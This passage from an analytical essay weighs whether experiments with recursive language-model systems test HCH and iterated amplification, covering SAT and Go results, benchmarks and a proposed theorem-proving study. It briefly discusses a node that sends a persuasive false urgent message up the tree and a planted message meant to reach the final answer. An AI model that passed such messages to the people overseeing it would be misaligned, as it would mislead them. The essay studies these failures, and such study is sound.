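Each added level multiplies the computation for a full tree by about ten, so the extra levels are only worth building if the task needs them, and many tasks don't. If someone asks how many of 3,182 trivia questions are about locations, the root can write all 3,182 sub-questions before it has any answers, then add up the replies in code. A task is *flat* if one node can split the input and combine the results like this. In a *nested* task, a sub-problem has sub-problems of its own, which appear only while a node is solving it. For example, a mathematician may decide that a theorem would follow from a lemma, and find out only while working on the lemma that it depends on another one.

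| Task | How it splits | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Needle retrieval | The root cuts the text into pieces and asks about each piece. Only the piece with the needle matters. | Flat |
| OOLONG | Every line needs a label, and no label depends on another. Code counts the labels. | Flat |
| OOLONG-Pairs | Every line needs a label. Code then finds the users who meet the conditions and lists the pairs. | Flat |
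| Game-tree search | A move is good only if every reply to it is bad, which depends on the moves after that, and so on to the end of the game. | Nested |
| Satisfiability (SAT): can any assignment of true and false values meet a list of conditions? | Setting one variable simplifies the conditions. What to try next depends on what is left. | Nested |

Zhang and colleagues rank the three text tasks by how fast the work grows with prompt length, with OOLONG-Pairs at the top. This ranking is about how wide a tree has to be, not how deep.

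OOLONG-Pairs also needs less judgement than its ranking suggests. All 20 questions set conditions on each user separately, for example that one user asked at least two questions about numbers and the other asked about both a place and a person. Once the model has labelled every line, a program can list the pairs. A harder version might ask which users seem to share an interest, which would take a judgement for every pair. But the root could start all of those comparisons from a single loop, so that task wouldn't need deep recursion either.

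It is therefore odd that OOLONG-Pairs is where GPT-5 gained most from higher depth limits. If the gain is real, sub-calls may have labelled lines more accurately when they could split their batches further. The root could have done the same by sending smaller batches.

BrowseComp-Plus is a less clear case. One document may contain the name needed to find the next, so the root can't write every sub-question at the start. But each clue comes back to the root, which can then write the next sub-question, so several turns at depth 1 are enough.

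### Training a model to search

The logic puzzles that Yang and colleagues used to train their recursive model are SAT problems written as stories. In one training example, five scientists are deciding whether to join a project, and the model has to say whether all of these conditions can hold:

1. Alice joins or Carol doesn't.
2. Alice doesn't join or Carol does.
3. Alice joins or Carol does.
4. Alice doesn't join or Carol doesn't.
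5. Carol doesn't join or Eve doesn't.

The top-level context finds that no single condition determines the value of a variable, so it opens a new context in which Alice joins. That context opens another in which Carol joins too. The innermost context finds that condition 4 fails and returns "No". Carol staying out would break condition 2, so the context in which Alice joins also returns "No". The top-level context then tries leaving Alice out. Condition 1 now requires Carol to stay out and condition 3 requires her to join, so the puzzle has no solution.

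To produce examples like this, Yang and colleagues ran DPLL, a standard search program that sets one variable at a time, and recorded its steps. They cut each record into pieces that ended with a call, a return or the final answer. They then trained the model to write each piece from only the text that its context would contain at that point. They did not score the model on text that the surrounding program inserts, such as the answer to a call.

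They trained a three-billion-parameter model on easy and medium puzzles, then tested it on 100 new puzzles at each of three levels. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

| Model | Easy (4 to 19 conditions) | Medium (20 to 30) | Hard (31 to 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained recursive model | 98 | 95 | 64 |
| Qwen3-235B | 88.0 | 64.8 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-14B | 84.3 | 55.2 | 46.4 |
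| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 55.2 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 65.1 | 58.1 | 52.9 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The score of 64% on hard puzzles is better than chance (p ≈ 0.007), and the model had never trained on puzzles that long. But each puzzle has only two possible answers, so if the model solved a share *s* of the hard puzzles and guessed the rest, then *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 0.64, which gives *s* = 0.28.

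The comparison with the other models shows little about recursion, because those models had no special training on the puzzles. Yang and colleagues took the models' scores from the paper that introduced the benchmark. Training the same small model on the same searches written out as one long sequence would be more informative, and Yang and colleagues ran a comparison of that kind on Go.

### Three ways to write the same proof

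The Go task was to decide whether the player to move can force a win from a given position on a 4×4 board. A program worked out the correct answer for each position and wrote a proof of it. A proof that a position is winning needs only one move that leaves the opponent in a losing position, while a proof that a position is losing must show that every legal move leaves the opponent in a winning one.

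Yang and colleagues then trained three copies of a very small network, with 3.18 million parameters, on the same proofs in different formats:

- The chain-of-thought model wrote the whole proof as one sequence.
- The PENCIL model, which used an earlier method from the same group, also worked in one context but erased each finished sub-proof and kept only its result.
- The recursive model opened a new context for each position and returned only "win" or "lose" to the context above.

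| | Chain of thought | PENCIL | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search, familiar lengths | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Exact search, longer than in training | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Right final answer, familiar lengths | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Right final answer with a valid proof, familiar lengths | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |

For the first two rows, a model had to predict every token of the program's search. It saw the correct text up to each point, so an early mistake couldn't affect later predictions, but a single wrong token made the whole attempt a failure. For the second row, the models trained on the 80,000 shortest proofs, and the test positions came from the 20,000 longest.

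The recursive model coped better with long proofs, probably because its contexts stayed about the same size. In the training set for the second row, a proof averaged 997 tokens in 34.6 contexts, or 29 tokens per context. The longer test proofs averaged 9,876 tokens in 316.4 contexts, or 31 per context. A long proof therefore consisted mostly of more small problems like those the model had been trained on. The chain-of-thought model, by contrast, had to continue a single sequence to about ten times its usual length. However, the recursive format took over 40% more tokens in total.

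Even so, the recursive model failed on most of the long proofs. A small error rate per context could explain this. If the model handled 99.7% of contexts perfectly, it would get through 316 of them without a mistake only about 39% of the time, which is very close to its actual score.

Most of these differences don't show up in the final answers. When the models worked through 256 positions by themselves, all three picked the right winner more than 96% of the time. Yang and colleagues then replayed the proofs to check that every move was legal, every returned result was correct and every conclusion followed. The chain-of-thought model gave the right answer with an invalid proof on about 39 of the 256 positions, compared with about 6 for the recursive model. With two possible answers and such a small board, a model can often pick the winner without doing the search properly.

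The same doubt applies to the SAT results, because they are based only on final yes-or-no answers. A recursive model could open the right kinds of contexts, make mistakes in several of them and still give the right answer.

### How deep the calls went

Yang and colleagues measured each run's total length and the length of its longest context, so the depth has to be inferred. The SAT calls could nest up to 15 deep in training, and possibly deeper on the test puzzles, which had no cap on the number of variables.

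A position on a 4×4 Go board has at most 16 legal moves, so a proof with two levels of calls has at most 1 + 16 + 256 = 273 contexts. The long test proofs averaged 316 contexts, so at least some must have had three or more levels. They probably went much deeper, because a proof has to follow each line of play until a player has no legal move.

Like Gandhi and colleagues, however, Yang and colleagues compare recursion only with no recursion, not with recursion limited to one or two levels.

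### Code in place of depth

Neither puzzle needs a tree of model calls if the model can write code. A short Python program can run the same search as the SAT model without making mistakes, and would solve a puzzle with 50 conditions almost instantly. The model would still have to turn the story into conditions, but an RLM could do that at depth 0.

The program that found the right answers for 4×4 Go didn't use a deep tree either. It marked every finished position as won or lost, then worked backwards from those until it could settle no more positions. A 4×4 board has only 3^16, or about 43 million, arrangements, so a table of them all fits easily in an ordinary computer's memory.

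The two games differ more in theory. A program can solve SAT by trying every assignment in turn and remembering only the current one, so constant depth is enough if time doesn't matter. Go on boards of any size, with the basic ko rule (which stops players from immediately retaking a single stone), is among the hardest problems in EXP, so constant depth can't solve it with polynomial-length contexts unless PSPACE equals EXP.

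Code can also do the bookkeeping when every step of a task needs a model's judgement. An RLM's root could keep a list of unfinished sub-problems in a Python variable, much like the stack of paused contexts in Yang and colleagues' system. Its code would send the latest sub-problem to a plain model, which would return either an answer or smaller sub-problems to add to the list. The system would work through the same tree of sub-problems with a depth of 1. This doesn't contradict the limit on constant depth, because that limit counts the controlling program's storage as well as the text in its contexts, and a Python session can store far more than one context can.

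Two studies of single models suggest why keeping some record outside the model is useful. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2026) found that standard transformers could handle longer flat sequences than those in their training but quickly got worse on more deeply nested expressions. The abstract attributes this to their inability to keep track of several unfinished levels at once. *Unraveling Syntax* (Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio, 2026) found that small transformers trained on artificial grammars could handle a phrase after a long stretch of text, but not after very deeply nested text, which was rare in their training.

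He's solution used a loop instead of a deep tree. One model finds a part of the expression that is ready to evaluate, such as 2 + 3 inside a larger formula, and another replaces it with its value. They repeat this on the shorter expression. Accuracy held up better at depths beyond those in training. The loop works because the whole expression is available from the start, so a nested formula can still be a flat task by the definition above.

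### Long reasoning at depth 1

The long reasoning problems that Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 come from a benchmark called LongCoT-mini. They tested the model alone and as an RLM with a depth limit of 1, each with and without the hints about splitting up the problems. The table shows the percentage solved:

| | Overall | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
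| Plain model | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Plain model with hints | 28.6 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| RLM | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| RLM with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the RLM did much better than the plain model in logic and chess but much worse in mathematics and computer science. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the drop, but they warn in their hints that trying to "just think harder" in the Python session scores about 0%. This suggests that the root was attempting whole problems instead of delegating the parts.

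With hints, the root gets a list of the parts and what each depends on, and its program works through this dependency graph in rounds. To check a new answer, the root judges whether it is plausible or asks another sub-call the same question in different words. If some parts depend on one another in a circle, the root guesses one value, works out the rest and checks whether they agree. Under the hints, the root's code may store answers, put them into questions and check them, but may not solve any part of the problem.

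So the program replaces the deep tree, and the model calls do the reasoning. By the definition above, these problems are mostly flat, because a single call can list all the parts before any part has an answer.

The hints don't fully explain the RLM's score. They lowered the plain model's overall score by 10 points, which fits Zhang and colleagues' view that this model had no way to work on the parts separately. In mathematics, though, the plain model with hints scored 37.0%, higher than the RLM with the same kind of advice. The people who wrote the hints knew how the problems were built, so the RLM's 65.6% doesn't show that GPT-5.2 can work out this method on its own. All the RLM runs had a recursion limit of 1, so they don't show whether a second level would have helped.

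### What this means for benchmarks

Wang's two tasks, needle retrieval and OOLONG, are both flat. HCH's extra levels are supposed to help when a question is too hard for one node to split and its parts are too hard for the next node to answer directly. Labelling a trivia question is not that hard, so we should expect a second level to add little except more hand-offs and more chances to make mistakes. A null result on these tasks is therefore nearly useless as evidence against HCH, and a loss mainly shows how much the extra hand-off hurts performance. By the same reasoning, GPT-5's gains on OOLONG-Pairs are weak evidence for HCH.

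Yuan and colleagues' tests on research reports are more relevant, because researchers often discover new questions as they work. The worse results that Yuan and colleagues found at greater depth are therefore stronger evidence, although their runs had at most six agents.

A better benchmark would use problems that a short program can't solve and whose subproblems emerge only during the work. It would need a way to check the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. Proving theorems in a formal language meets these conditions fairly well. A lemma may turn out to need lemmas of its own, a short program that tries every possible proof would take far too long, and a proof checker can verify each step.

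The main baseline for the deep system on such a benchmark should be a depth-1 system whose root keeps a list of unproved lemmas and sends them out one at a time. Both systems should have the same limit on calls. If the deep system did better, the likely reason would be that a node working on a lemma can plan its proof better than a root that has only a list, which is the advantage HCH depends on.

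## What shallow systems can show about amplification

When a language model scores higher with sub-calls than without them, it is tempting to count the result as evidence for HCH. The reasoning has four premises:

1. A language model can stand in for the human at each node.
2. A sub-call can stand in for a consultation between copies.
3. If the system scores higher than the model alone, delegation has made it more capable.
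4. The gain continues as the tree gets deeper.

If all four were true, a deep enough system would be far more capable than any single node, which is what supporters expect of HCH.

### Who makes the argument

Zhang and colleagues present RLMs as a way to handle long prompts, and they don't claim to be testing HCH or iterated amplification. They cite the OpenAI work on summarising books, which Christiano co-wrote, but only as an example of a method for long texts. They hope that training models to act as RLMs will give developers another way to improve performance.

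Ought's *Factored Cognition Primer* comes closer. It is a tutorial on programs that call language models, and it teaches readers to "amplify" models like GPT-3 through recursive question-answering. Its chapter *Amplification* uses the word for any use of sub-calls to copies of the same agent. The reader writes a program that asks the model for helpful sub-questions, another that answers them, and a third that gives the model those answers as advice on the original question. Ought's *Recursive amplification* then adds a depth setting, which lets the sub-questions have sub-questions of their own.

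By this definition, any self-calling system amplifies its model, even if the answers get worse. A stricter definition also requires the system to become more capable, and that gain has to be measured. Ought can call a program with one layer of sub-questions "amplification" without claiming that the gain will continue for a hundred layers.

Others have treated experiments on models as tests of the idea. EleutherAI, a research group that studies language models, used nested arithmetic expressions to test factored cognition. A commenter discussing a different paper, in which a model trained on the conclusions of its own reasoning, compared that training to iterated amplification. The commenter said the comparison works to the extent that the language model simulates a human, and invited sceptics to look for cases where capability stopped growing or amplified systems became misaligned.

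### How well the evidence supports the premises

That condition is hard to meet. When the model in EleutherAI's experiment answered directly, it got only about 15% of the expressions at depth 1 right, where depth means how deeply the expression is nested, not levels of sub-calls. An adult with a pencil would get nearly all of them right. Mistakes increased with nesting, and EleutherAI suggested that the steps had become too complex for the model. Current models do sums like these easily, but they still differ from Hugh. They know many more facts than any one person, and they can give a fluent answer to a question that makes no sense without its context, as DeepSeek may have done with the magic numbers.

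However, nobody could run iterated amplification with perfect copies of a person either. One commenter expected the "humans" in any realistic version to be vague imitations that would behave sensibly only in familiar situations and for a short time. A language model is a much better stand-in for those imitations than for Hugh. Experiments on models are therefore more informative about iterated amplification as people could carry it out than about HCH as Christiano defined it.

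The second premise has the best support. The exchange between a caller and a sub-call is the same as in weak HCH, though the match is looser in some systems. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 a smaller model as its helper. In Ought's tutorial, the model writes its sub-questions before it sees any answers, so it can't follow up on a surprising answer as Hugh could. An RLM can, because the root runs for many turns.

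The evidence that delegation causes the higher scores is mixed. GPT-5 made most of its gain over the plain model with the Python session alone, without sub-calls. Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenCode, a coding agent, with the prompt stored in a file. It scored higher than the depth-1 RLM on two of the four tasks and only four points lower on OOLONG. But on OOLONG-Pairs, OpenCode scored close to zero, and sub-calls raised GPT-5's score. This fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation that code can't judge what a sentence means, so in several cases a model without sub-calls had to label lines by searching for keywords. Delegation seems to help when a task needs many small judgements about meaning.

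The premise that gains continue with depth has the least support. Beyond depth 1, scores rose, fell or stayed level depending on the model and the task, and the largest gain with a clean comparison was measured on 20 questions.

### What a gain at depth 1 supports

Suppose a model scores 40% alone and 60% at depth 1. If each further level adds half as much as the one before, the scores approach but never reach 80%. If each level instead closes a third of the remaining gap to 100%, as the first one did, the system passes 90% at depth 5. If errors build up faster than the extra work removes them, the score might drop to 55% at depth 2. All three patterns start with the same two scores, so a gain at depth 1 is good evidence that one step of delegation helps, but it gives almost no indication of which pattern the system will follow.

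A percentage score also cannot rise above 100%, while the claim about HCH is that capability keeps growing with depth. To see growth over many levels, researchers would have to measure how hard a problem the system can solve at each depth.

A gain at depth 1 is the first step in the induction behind iterated amplification. Copies of the distilled model must then outperform that model alone, and the same must hold for each later model. Researchers could test this with fairly modest resources by distilling a depth-1 system into a single model and checking whether copies of the new model improve on it by as much as in the first round. If the gain shrinks every round, the process will stall even though each depth-1 experiment succeeds.

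Some failures might also appear only in large trees. In Wentworth's example, a copy far down the tree ignores its question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is persuasive, whoever reads it may pass it up, whether or not it is true. A very large tree would produce many such messages, and the most persuasive ones would reach the top, even if every copy meant well. A tree of four or eleven nodes allows very little of this selection, so a successful experiment at that size can't rule the problem out.

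Wentworth argues that using this approach to align AI would require the large majority of real intellectual problems to split into parts. A gain on one benchmark only adds another example of problems that do, and nobody disputed that such problems exist.

### What a loss at depth 2 supports

Wang concludes that recursion at depth 2 "breaks current models". Even if further runs confirmed the losses, they might not occur in later models or under different instructions.

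Raising the depth limit only gives a node the option of consulting copies that have helpers of their own. A careful person who found that this made things worse would stop doing it. So when a model does worse at a higher limit, one likely reason is that it delegates when it shouldn't or writes bad questions. Both are failures of judgement at individual nodes, and HCH assumes nodes with good judgement. Changes in the instructions or the extra Python sessions below the root could also explain the worse results.

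William Saunders, an alignment researcher, described three ways to picture the nodes of HCH:

- Bob is a worker hired through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. He sees one question, thinks briefly, and asks sub-questions or answers. The hope for safety rests on Bob being well-intentioned and reasoning in ordinary human ways.
- Alice leads a team of safety researchers that writes down 100 million possible questions. For each one, they list the sub-questions to ask and write simple code to combine the answers. The "human" is then just a lookup in this table.
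- Alice's team writes a manual on how to split questions safely. Bob studies it and applies it, and the team monitors his work. The team has also run many experiments with people like Bob, so it has a good idea of what he will do.

Saunders thinks the first picture is an incomplete reason to expect HCH to be safe. He would find it hard to trust such a system to keep growing without something going wrong, such as handing control to an unsafe process. In the other two pictures, people have thought about such problems before the tree starts work.

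A model in a typical depth experiment gets a few pages of instructions, written mainly to explain how the software works, and has rarely practised splitting questions for copies of itself. Changes to those instructions noticeably altered how GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder delegated.

Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a four-billion-parameter model, as a depth-1 RLM, to find and reproduce particular passages in a long text. It was trained on texts of up to 64,000 tokens with two target passages, and its performance carried over to texts of up to a million tokens with eight passages. In the logic puzzles of Yang and colleagues, the trained nodes are closer to Alice's table, because one rule covers every question they receive.

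Copies of a single model also have an advantage over human organisations here. An organisation has to train each new employee, but teaching one model to work together carefully teaches every copy. Wentworth, who is otherwise very sceptical of HCH, accepted this point, but added that proposals that depend on it should make it more central and that researchers should make testing it a high priority. Wang's experiment, like most others, does not use this advantage.

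Wei Dai, a regular commenter on Christiano's proposals, pointed out to Saunders that preparation undercuts part of HCH's original appeal. Researchers weren't supposed to have to solve every important problem about reasoning in advance, because the people in the tree would bring their own good sense. If Bob is only a compact way of storing Alice's table, Alice's team has to solve those problems. Saunders partly agreed, but said that Bob can still handle things the team didn't foresee, such as a typo in a question. The defence against a loss at depth 2 therefore weakens another argument for HCH, because the more preparation the nodes need, the less ordinary human judgement contributes to a success.

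A loss is still decent evidence that changing a setting alone is unlikely to make deep recursion work. Yuan and colleagues' results with full agents at every level strengthen that conclusion.

### Accuracy and faithfulness

None of the depth experiments tested HCH's second claim, that its answers stay faithful to the judgement of the person it copies. Their benchmarks have answer keys, which are enough to judge answers to a question such as which category is more common. Faithfulness matters for questions where the right answer depends on what someone cares about, such as whether Hugh's friend should have eye surgery.

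Accuracy is also not a reliable measure of faithfulness. Christiano's supporters accept that HCH would make honest mistakes, so a wrong answer need not be unfaithful. A system could also score 100% on a benchmark through steps that Hugh would never endorse, since the answer key contains only the final answers.

The word "faithfulness" has another meaning in research on language models, which makes it easy to think that someone has already tested the claim. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* compares three ways to have a model reason before it answers:

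- The model writes its reasoning step by step.
- The model writes a series of sub-questions and answers them, all in one context.
- The model writes sub-questions, and a fresh context answers each one.

The last method is a small self-calling system. Faithfulness here means that the model's written reasoning actually produces its answer. One way to check this is to change a step in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

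Suppose a model recommends the surgery because it puts appearance above the friend's job, and says so. Its reasoning is faithful in this sense, but the friend would reject it. If the model instead recommends glasses, as the friend would have, but makes up the explanation afterwards, its advice matches the friend's judgement and its reasoning is unfaithful. Faithful reasoning would be very useful for checking HCH's claim, because people could read the tree and trust that it shows how the answer came about, though they would still have to decide whether they agreed with the reasoning.

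### Wei Dai's question

Wei Dai raised a broader challenge to iterated amplification. Language models have trained on close to everything people have written, yet nobody seems able to raise their capabilities without limit by amplifying them. AI companies instead rely mostly on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. Wei Dai asked whether this impression was right and, if so, whether the problem lies in language models, in human reasoning (in which case HCH was never going to work), or in reasoning itself (if no reasoner can improve without limit just by repeating the process).

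The most detailed reply blamed both a deficiency in language models that developers can fix and a limit on reasoning itself that HCH also faces. The limit exists, according to the reply, because thinking can't make up for missing evidence. Observing something often takes far less effort than working it out. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless, no matter how long anyone thinks about it.

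This is a good objection to the claim that HCH could do anything an economy can. Economies build laboratories and run experiments, while a tree of people in boxes can only reason about what they already know or can look up. The objection is weaker against HCH as a definition of someone's considered judgement, because the person thinking alone for a long time would lack that evidence too. In a separate discussion, Wentworth said that what people already know provides far more evidence than any single experiment, but that he would be much more optimistic about HCH if it could run its own experiments.

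The same reply pointed out that much of the progress from reinforcement learning comes from something like distillation, in which the model takes a long time to solve a problem, then trains to solve it faster. Another commenter agreed but thought this works only if the model already has a good sense of which approaches are promising. This commenter thought checkable problems in mathematics and programming can provide that sense up to the human level and somewhat beyond, but no further.

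A third commenter doubted that models have run out of human writing to train on, citing an estimate of up to 160 trillion tokens of high-quality web text, compared with about 15 trillion in the training data of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The commenter also asked how iterated amplification differs from what companies already do.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and iterated amplification get their training signals from different sources. The first needs a program that can recognise a right answer, while amplification is meant for cases where no such program exists. OpenAI described amplification as a method for tasks that a human can neither perform nor judge as a whole. It assumes that the human can split a piece of the task into clear smaller parts and can do very small instances directly. In OpenAI's example, someone defending a computer network considers attacks on the servers,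 attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. In the smallest subtasks, a person only has to judge whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

Companies' preference for checkable rewards is therefore only weak evidence that amplification fails, since they would make the same choice if amplification worked but was slower or more expensive. The preference isn't evidence that amplification works either, and some people see reinforcement learning as a discouraging sign for amplification. One commenter argued that reinforcement learning doesn't really amplify a model, because it may not supply skills that the training data lacks.

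In a discussion of early agents such as Auto-GPT, a program that split a goal into tasks for a language model, one sceptic knew of no natural task where handing sub-problems to separate processes beat a well-written prompt. The gains from sub-calls on OOLONG-Pairs, and those of Gandhi and colleagues' trained agents, now count against that view. These gains don't answer Wei Dai's question about growth without limit.

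### When excuses stop being reasonable

Supporters of HCH can explain every disappointing result so far by saying that the trees were too small, the tasks didn't need deep decomposition, the helper was a weaker model, or nobody had trained the nodes. Each explanation is plausible, but if supporters can always produce another one, no experiment could count against HCH.

One supporter of amplification said that Ought had tended to choose experiments whose success would help show that the approach was safe, rather than ones whose failure would show that it couldn't work. In an argument with Wentworth, a defender noted that 100 rounds of amplification with two sub-questions per agent would approximate a bureaucracy of 2^100 agents, which could use strategies no real organisation can. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that someone could defend any idea by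 saying it behaves differently at an untested size.

Experiments cannot reach the idealised version of HCH, but they can test whether amplification keeps improving systems that people can build. If a system does not improve, an excuse is reasonable when it leads to a prediction. For example, if the excuse is that the nodes had no training, then trained nodes should gain from depth, which someone can test.

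Weak evidence can also add up. Suppose someone is 50% confident in the claim and thinks an experiment like Wang's would show a loss 60% of the time if the claim were true and 75% of the time if it were false. One loss lowers their confidence to about 44%, and five independent losses lower it to about 25%. In practice the losses aren't independent. If they all come from untrained nodes, repeating the same flawed experiment adds very little evidence. A better experiment might succeed 80% of the time if the claim were true and 30% of the time if it were false. A single failure would then lower 50% confidence to about 22%.

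Supporters have shown that they can make predictions before seeing results. Before anyone had played Ought's Relay game, one of them predicted that a hard programming problem would take the relay more than fifty times as long as one person working alone, or over 250 hours of labour. The same person expected a 45-minute problem to be much more manageable.

### An informative experiment

The main task should have nested subproblems, and proving theorems in a formal language would suit. Libraries of formal proofs record which lemmas each proof uses, so researchers could choose theorems that rest on chains of at least five lemmas and hide those lemmas from the system. The theorems should be recent or newly written, because a model may have memorised older ones. Depth is likely to be useful for these theorems but not certain to be, since a system could still find a shorter proof.

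Researchers would compare depth limits from 0 to 5 and log how deep each run actually goes. Every node should have the same model, tools and instructions at every limit. The seventh set-up would be the depth-1 system whose root works through a list of unproved lemmas.

Total computation should also be equal across depths. With two million tokens per run, a full tree with two sub-calls per node and a depth of 5 has 63 nodes and about 32,000 tokens for each. Ten sub-calls per node would leave 18 tokens for each node, so the tree has to stay narrow. The depth-0 system would use all two million tokens on one long attempt or on many shorter ones. A small fixed budget favours shallow trees, which was a weakness of the SAIGE experiment, so the comparison should be repeated with eight million tokens. If HCH's supporters are right, the best depth should increase with the budget.

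Half the runs would use untrained nodes and half would use nodes that had practised delegating on easier theorems and studied a manual of the kind Saunders describes. The agents at depth 0 should get as much training, or the experiment would compare trained agents with untrained ones. If depth raised the success rate from 60% to 70%, about 360 theorems at each limit would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and using the same theorems at every limit would raise that chance. Three runs per theorem would show how much of the variation is random.

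A proof checker leaves no room for anyone's values, so faithfulness needs separate tasks. Volunteers could each bring a real decision that depends on what they care about, and write down their circumstances and priorities. Each would spend two days on the question and record a conclusion before seeing the system's answer, since a persuasive answer might otherwise change their mind. The researchers would then measure three things at each depth:

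- how often the system reaches the volunteer's conclusion
- how often the volunteer, shown a random node with everything that node saw, would have asked the same sub-questions and accepted the same answers
- how often a planted message, such as a claim that the person at the top urgently needs to know something irrelevant, travels from a document at the bottom to the final answer

The volunteers should also look at some complete trees, because every step can seem sensible by itself and still lead to a result nobody wanted, as in the YouTube example. Some volunteers should answer their question again months later. If people give the same answer only 80% of the time, no system can be expected to agree with them much more often than that.

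Before the first run, supporters and sceptics would each write down what they expect and which results would change their minds. The main possibilities are these:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Trained nodes solve more theorems with each level, and the best depth rises with the budget | Strong support for the claim that capability grows with depth, within the range tested |
| Scores rise at depth 1 and then stay level, although the runs go deeper | Evidence against continued growth. One step of delegation helps for a reason that extra levels don't improve. |
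| Untrained nodes get worse with depth, and trained nodes get better | Earlier losses came largely from lack of preparation |
| Trained nodes get worse with depth at both budgets | Strong evidence against the capability claim for models like these |
| The root with a list does as well as the best deep tree | Splitting problems works, but doesn't need deep recursion |
| Deeper systems solve more theorems, but volunteers reject more of their steps or the planted message gets through more often | Evidence against the faithfulness claim, even though capability grows |

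With seven set-ups, two kinds of node, 360 theorems and three runs each, the theorem part would take 15,120 runs at each budget, or about 151 billion tokens in total. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, that would cost about $151,000, not including training.
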